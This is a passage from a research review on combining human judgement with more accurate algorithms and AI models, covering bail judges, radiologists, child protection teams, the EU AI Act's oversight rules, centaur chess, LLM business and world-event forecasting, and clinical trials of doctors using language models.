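How much judges differ in the quality of their overrides is more useful for a court to know than the average. If every judge may override the algorithm, the many poor overrides can outweigh the few good ones, but banning overrides would also stop the judges who improve on it. A court could in principle track each judge's overrides and give more discretion to those who do well. However, a judge with thirty overrides might look skilled through luck, and removing discretion from the others could be unlawful. The court could still show judges their own records, which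 most have presumably never seen.

### Why radiologists gained little from good predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz examined how experts combine a machine's information with their own. In their experiment, professional radiologists worked individually to read chest X-rays from past patients, with or without an AI system's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history.

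The AI system alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history, which the AI system lacked, did improve their accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with those of an ideal reader who combines all the evidence correctly, and identified two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI system's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they double-counted shared evidence, as described earlier.

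A radiologist can give an AI system's advice too little weight or too much, and these mistakes call for opposite corrections. Suppose the system detects a faint sign of fluid that the radiologist has missed. The radiologist should change the diagnosis substantially but changes it only a little. On the next X-ray, the system flags an ambiguous shadow that the radiologist has already noticed. This adds almost nothing, but the radiologist takes it as confirmation. Telling the radiologist to trust the system more would help with the first X-ray and do harm with the second.

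Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI system, and seldom to a radiologist with AI help, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes. The Swedish mammography trial had a more favorable result, but its radiologists were treating real patients and could learn from follow-up tests, while the radiologists in Agarwal's study read old cases.

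### What separates the successes from the failures

The child protection teams and the radiologists both had information that the machine lacked. The teams knew exactly what that information was, because the score covered the past and the phone call covered the present, so a worker could treat the two as separate evidence. But a radiologist looking at the same image as an AI system can't easily tell which features the system has already taken into account.

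Grimon and Mills suggest that designers might deliberately withhold some information from an algorithm so that people keep a clear advantage. This is risky as a general rule. Leaving out the allegation makes the algorithm less accurate, which is worthwhile only if people use the allegation better as a result. No study has compared the same team using narrow and broad versions of the same algorithm. An agency could get some of the benefit more easily by telling staff exactly what information the algorithm does and doesn't have.

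Discussion time probably matters as well. The child protection teams discussed a report for about 20 minutes on average, and the score did not significantly change this. Even if summarising the records saves effort, a team needs enough meeting time to spend that effort on the allegation. An agency that halved the length of its meetings in response to the tool might lose the benefit. Gains were greater in long discussions, which fits this explanation, but teams also talk longer about difficult cases, so the trial does not show that the extra time caused the greater gains.

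Feedback seems to have mattered less than the laboratory evidence would suggest. The teams did not see the hospital records, so they seldom learned whether a child they had decided not to visit was later hurt. The effect was about the same size in each of the first three quarters of the trial, with no sign that workers were learning to use the score better. Perhaps they did not need to, because a team that uses a score to organise its discussion can benefit without knowing how often the score is wrong. Someone who must decide whether to accept a recommendation, as judges do, needs to know how often it is wrong, but judges get no feedback on the people they detain.

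People may also have aims that the prediction leaves out. The score predicted foster care, but the teams also had to consider the law, the burden of an investigation on the family and the likely benefit of a visit. Grimon and Mills estimate that relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided teams investigated, with no sign of better protection for them. An override that looks wrong when judged only by the predicted outcome may therefore be right when the other aims are considered. But people could use the same argument to excuse almost any override, so an organisation should state its other aims beforehand and measure them too.

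The last difference is in how the decision affects the person making it. Judges may face public anger if someone they release commits a serious crime, but they seldom hear about it when they detain someone unnecessarily. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. One explanation is that the recommendation let judges share the blame if the release went badly.

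Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and that they returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, so public scrutiny made judges follow the algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions.

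A hiring panel could respond to blame in the same way. If it hires the algorithm's first choice and the person does badly, it can point to the ranking, but it loses that excuse if it overrules the ranking. Members with good reasons to disagree may then keep quiet. The child protection workers faced no penalty for departing from the score, which may be one reason they did not simply follow it.

### What European law requires

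European law will soon demand human oversight of many such systems. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
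- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system safely.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate confirmation is important because two-person crews in the flight simulator caught no more of the machine's errors than people working alone. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

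The high-risk category includes software that ranks job applicants, so an employer in the EU would have to arrange oversight of the hiring panel's algorithm. The duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

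Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, and does not require anyone to show that their interventions improve decisions. A court like the one Angelova and colleagues studied could train its judges, warn them about automation bias and let them override any recommendation, and most of the judges might still do no better than random when they overrode one.

### Does a duty of oversight give false assurance?

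In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors. He also argues that because the policies assume people can do this, they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

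Green proposes to put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the proposal through a democratic process.

The bail and radiology results support Green's first point, but the Colorado trial is a counterexample. Social workers with full discretion appear to have used a score well, probably better than if a rule had forced them to follow it. But the agency also did much of what Green asks for by training its workers on the score's limits and allowing a randomised trial before relying on the tool. The trial therefore weakens his claim about what people can do but supports his view that agencies should test oversight before they trust it.

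Oversight can also serve purposes besides accuracy if officials have the time and authority to reconsider a case. A person can hear an objection, give reasons and take responsibility. Colorado's law requires evidence other than a score before the agency investigates a family, which protects families whether or not it improves the average decision. An official who approves hundreds of recommendations a day can be blamed for them but can't give people a real hearing.

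Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of AI*, accepts that human overseers are often unreliable and asks how institutions can plan for this. He borrows from democratic government, which limits officials' power instead of assuming they are wise. His principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions and having several people decide together. Group decisions need care, because a group can also agree too readily with a machine.

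Green's remedy, public review, cannot replace a person who looks at the individual case. A review can show that an algorithm is accurate on average, but it can't detect that one applicant's file contains someone else's criminal record. The two kinds of oversight catch different errors. The strongest part of Green's argument is the demand for evidence that having people review individual cases works.

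Employers could produce some of that evidence before the rules take effect. An employer with many similar vacancies could randomly decide which hiring panels see the algorithm's ranking, then count how many of the panels' hires succeed and how many fail. It could then use the method that Ben-Michael and colleagues applied to bail decisions to test whether the ranking reduced mistakes, including the rejection of good applicants. The results would not show whether every panel uses the ranking well.

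## What can people add when the machine is more accurate?

When a machine is much more accurate than the people working with it, combining their judgments with its answers usually doesn't improve accuracy and often lowers it. People can still supply facts the machine lacks, set its goals, check its results and take responsibility for its decisions, but most of that work does not require a person to decide every case. Except for some chess teams, the evidence on accuracy comes from individuals or from answers that were given separately and then pooled, not from groups that talked.

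### Chess, the longest record

In June 1998 Garry Kasparov played chess against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, each using a computer. A player who posted a history of such events as Ozymandias (2019) counts eight main "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, in which entrants could use any mix of people and chess programs (engines).

Human-computer teams did well in a chess event that Kasparov described in a 2010 essay, quoted on the blog Teeming Multitudes (2010). He wrote that Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs running three computers won the event, ahead of grandmasters with better hardware. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at directing the computers to the positions that needed a deep search.

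In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Ken Regan later compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines alone from the same years, using a stronger engine from 2013 to assess the moves. When he ranked the performances by how often the moves matched that engine's choice, freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places. On the average size of errors, they did slightly worse than the engines. The teams were probably ahead overall, but by less than the tournament stories suggest.

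Hardware was already narrowing the gap between engines and human-led teams. In qualifying for the sixth of the eight events, an engine running on 32 processors outperformed the human-led teams, as the organiser Arno Nickel reported (Nickel, in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*).

The best evidence from later years comes from a 30-player tournament in 2014. After 18 of the 29 rounds, Nickel (2014) counted 96 games between human-computer teams and engines playing alone (*The Freestyle Battle 2014*).

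| Teams playing | Won | Drawn | Lost | Teams' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| All games | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

A lead of that size over 96 games could be chance, and the teams had White, which moves first, more often than Black. They only tied with one privately built engine on powerful hardware, with four wins each and 22 draws. Some of the "engine" entries came from players who normally played themselves but let a program play for them when they were busy.

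One game from that event shows what people could still contribute, and how they could fail to do so. Black had a winning queen check that several engines rated as no better than a draw. In a later test, Houdini, one of the strongest programs of the time, took 80 minutes to rank the move first. Black trusted the engines, traded pieces and drew. His opponent was watching a different engine, so he had spotted the danger while Black was thinking.

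Little is recorded after 2014. Ozymandias lists only one more sponsored tournament, in 2017. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (February 2024), engines had for years been too strong for human help to make sense, and a program now chose between them. This is a commentator's judgement rather than a match result, but the gap in playing strength makes it easy to believe. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that in 2025 an engine beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2 in fast games that the engine started without one of its knights. The teams' advantage was therefore small by 2014 and had probably gone by the early 2020s. Nobody seems to have played the matches needed to date its disappearance more precisely.

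Correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, may be an exception. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* says that people and engines still research openings together. That doesn't show how well an engine would do with the same time and no human partner.

### A different skill from playing well

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed 112 players through ordinary chess tournaments, tournaments where people consulted engines, and tournaments where engines played alone after people had chosen and tuned them. In ordinary chess, a player whose rating was one standard deviation higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In the tournaments with engines, ratings hardly predicted results, but a player's earlier record of working with engines did. Skill at working with engines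 was unrelated, or even negatively related, to playing well unaided.

Draws, though, rose from 39% of ordinary games to 54% with engines' help and 77% when engines played alone, leaving less room to affect the result. Because both sides had engines in the last two formats, the study can't show whether the people improved on the engines.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) describes an extreme form of the dominance trap discussed earlier. If an engine finds the best move in 98 of 100 positions, a person reviewing its moves can correct at most two and could replace any of the other 98 with a worse move.

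In theory, people may still have something to add. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) paired a program trained to imitate human players with a much stronger chess engine, and found a high potential for the pair to beat either alone. This suggests that weaker players sometimes have the better move. Because the human player was simulated, the result leaves open whether a real person could tell when their own move was better.

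### Thirty ventures, one ranking

Business forecasts ought to leave more room for human judgement than chess, where people and machines see the same board and nothing is hidden. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested this in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. They used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so neither people nor language models could know the outcome. Both predicted which projects would raise more, working from the same written summaries.

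Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order. The 346 managers judged three pairs each, and the researchers pooled their answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a ranking unrelated to the truth.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
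|---|---|---|
| Best model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |
| Best model and best investor, equal weights | 0.67 | Not reported |

Adding the best investor made the best model worse. An obvious objection is that equal weights are a poor choice when one forecaster is so much better, so it is worth asking what better weights would have done. The published figures allow an estimate. If both sets of scores are put on the same scale, the equal-weight combination has a correlation with the outcome of

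(r_M + r_H) / √(2(1 + c))

where r_M and r_H are the model's and the investor's own correlations with the outcome, and c is the correlation between their two rankings. For the answer to be 0.67, c must be about 0.58. The investor deserves positive weight only if r_H is greater than c × r_M, which here means 0.45 against 0.43. That is nearly a tie, so the best weight on the investor is about 5%, and the gain is too small to see.

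The investor's accuracy was not the only obstacle. The same person with more independent opinions would have been useful, as the formula shows.

| Correlation between the two rankings | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (estimated from the tournament) | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The investors mostly picked up the same information as the model, but less accurately. The study's design made this likely, because the summaries left out names, pictures and the money pledged so far, and the investors worked under supervision without other technology. An investor making a real decision might know, for example, that the founder's last company never shipped its product. Csaszar and colleagues have shown that people add little to a more accurate model when both read the same summaries, but this doesn't show that people add little to investment decisions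 in general.

The size of the gap is uncertain too. With only 30 projects, the difference between the best model and the best investor falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.063). The best model was also picked from 19 after the results were in, and it scored about 0.63 on a second set of 26 projects.

The choice of measure matters even more. Suppose an investor can back only five projects. The managers' top five raised 85% as much money as the five most successful projects did, while the best investor's top five raised 50%. Although the managers ordered the failures poorly, they were good at spotting the few big successes, which is what an investor needs. Several models did as well or slightly better, so the managers still had no advantage over the best models, but a rank correlation of 0.19 greatly understates how useful their forecasts were.

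### Forecasters and bots at the same level

Combining human and machine judgments should work better when the two are closer in accuracy, as they now are in forecasting world events. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting site, using questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The spring round was similarly close, but a year before that round the professionals had led by 20 points.

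The comparison scored the two teams separately, so it does not show how well they would have done together. Averaging the forecasts of two equally good forecasters nearly always helps, but Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tend to err in the same direction on such questions, which suggests the gain would be modest.

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, is the closest test of combining human and machine forecasts. It found that the pooled forecasts of twelve language models were about as accurate as those of 925 people on 31 questions. Showing two of the models the human crowd's median forecast improved their accuracy by 17% to 28%, but simply averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. Similarly, formulas have often made better use of machine advice than people do.

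Those models are now far out of date. If bots keep improving at anything like their recent pace, they and professionals may be evenly matched only briefly, so a test with current bots and professionals would have to happen soon to fall within that period.

### Doctors with language models

Medicine has the best randomised evidence on professionals working with a language model that may be better at the task. Ethan Goh and colleagues ran two of the main trials. In the first, published in 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. In the second, published in 2025, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients, such as which test or treatment should come next.

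In a third trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) by Everett and colleagues, seventy clinicians worked on diagnostic cases. Some saw the model's opinion before giving their own, some gave their own first, and others had only the usual resources. In both assisted groups, the model then wrote an explanation of where the two opinions agreed and differed.

| Trial | Gain from using the model | The model alone |
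|---|---|---|
| Goh, diagnosis | 2 points, not significant | 16 points above doctors without it |
| Goh, patient management | 6.5 points | About level with doctors who used it |
| Everett, model first | 10 points, to 85% | 90% |
| Everett, doctor first | 7 points, to 82% | 90% |

The later trials show augmentation but not complementarity, since no group of doctors beat the model alone. Results for the two orders in Everett's trial did not differ significantly, which fits the inconclusive results from groups that saw advice before or after talking.

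The results in the first row may differ from those in the last two because of how the help was provided. In Goh's first trial, doctors could ask a chatbot whatever they liked, while the researchers had written a careful prompt for the model's solo attempt. Everett's clinicians received a full opinion on every case and a list of disagreements to settle. But the trials also used different cases and different versions of the technology, so this explanation is only tentative.

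Doctors who rely on a good model are also exposed to its mistakes. Qazi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. The training did not make them reliable at catching errors, since those who received advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors.

All of these trials started from a written case, so someone had already talked to the patient, examined the right places and selected the details that mattered. Outperforming doctors on the finished text is not evidence that a model could have produced it, and that earlier work is an obvious place for people to contribute. Wittman's 1941 scale divided the work in the same way. The trials also tested clinicians one at a time, so they provide little evidence about a hospital team discussing a difficult patient.

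### Is accuracy the right test?

This report has so far treated the more accurate answer as the better one. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that comparing accuracy is not enough. Complementarity is relative, so two bad judges can achieve it by being slightly less bad together. It doesn't measure how large the gain is or how much staff time it takes and, as noted earlier, it can hide worse results for some groups. It also describes past cases with known outcomes, whereas a patient wants to know whether to accept today's diagnosis.

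Ferrario and colleagues propose to treat complementarity as one piece of evidence among several. They draw on the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right, and they apply this to the whole process of a person working with a machine. A record of beating both the person and the machine alone is good evidence that this process is reliable. So is evidence that it predicts the right thing, that it has been validated on the kind of case at hand, and that an institution trains its staff, monitors errors, controls updates and holds someone responsible.

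This is a sensible account of what a patient or regulator should ask for, but a much weaker defence of keeping a person in each decision. Ferrario and colleagues concede that no combination could beat a perfect machine, and that a person who simply deferred to it could still be part of a reliable process. They call this a degenerate case, but the same reasoning can also apply to an imperfect machine. If a machine is right 95% of the time and people who overrule it are usually wrong, deferring is again the more reliable process. Most of the other evidence on their list concerns how an institution tests and runs the system, which it could do just as well if nobody reviewed individual answers.

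### What needs a person in every case

The strongest reply to the wider case for human judgement is that people must choose aims, weigh values and take responsibility, but can do so without deciding each case. How far this reply succeeds depends on the job.

People can decide how much each outcome matters, and the machine can then apply that judgment. Suppose a hiring panel decides that a bad appointment does three times as much harm as a good one does good. Appointing someone is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 75%, because at 75% the expected gain equals the expected harm. The panel has to supply the ratio, because records of earlier hires don't contain it. A machine with well-calibrated probabilities can then apply it to every applicant more consistently than the panel would.

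Aims are harder to settle in advance. The algorithm predicts a performance score, but the panel may not realize that it also wants someone who can train the others until it meets an excellent candidate with a dull record. People often learn what they want by facing particular choices. This is a reason for the panel to look at some real cases and revise its criteria, but not to let each member adjust the ranking by feel, which would bring back the errors that the algorithm had removed.

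The random checks suggested earlier for deferral will often be enough to notice that the world has changed, without someone seeing every case. Suppose the machine's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. In 100 randomly chosen cases, the errors would rise from about five to about fifteen. An alarm set at ten errors would go off about 3% of the time if accuracy had not changed and about 94% of the time if it had, however many cases the machine had decided. But the method depends on learning the right answers, which a hiring panel seldom does. A sample will also miss a single bizarre case, which people reading every file might catch if they were still paying attention after months of finding nothing wrong.

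Accountability requires a named person with the power to change or stop the system. That could be the person who chose it, set its threshold and decided how to check it, rather than an official who has no time to examine each recommendation.

The case for leaving decisions to a more accurate machine is weakest on legitimacy. Someone refused a job, a loan or bail may reasonably want to put their side to a person who can change the outcome, even if the machine is right more often. An appeal allows this without a human verdict on every case, and it directs human attention to cases where somebody has something to add. But people appeal only if they know that a decision was made about them and have the confidence to challenge it, and a rejected applicant usually knows neither the reason nor the score. When a decision takes away someone's liberty or children, a hearing in every case is worth some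 loss of accuracy, because such cases are few and mistakes are hard to undo. Sorting thousands of job applications doesn't need a hearing in every case, provided that the law allows it.

Csaszar and colleagues start from accuracy and divide the work similarly. They think people add the most by framing the question and gathering information before the forecast, and by acting on the result afterward. Ciancarini and Pareschi likewise expect people to keep setting objectives, choosing tools and handling exceptions. Neither team has tested whether people do these jobs well. Groups may be better suited to them than to second-guessing predictions, since they can't settle a disagreement about what makes a good employee by looking up the answer. The early Minnesota software, which gave groups shared criteria and weights, helped most when members strongly disagreed at the start. An employer could use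 something similar to have the panel argue about the criteria before it sees any candidates' names.
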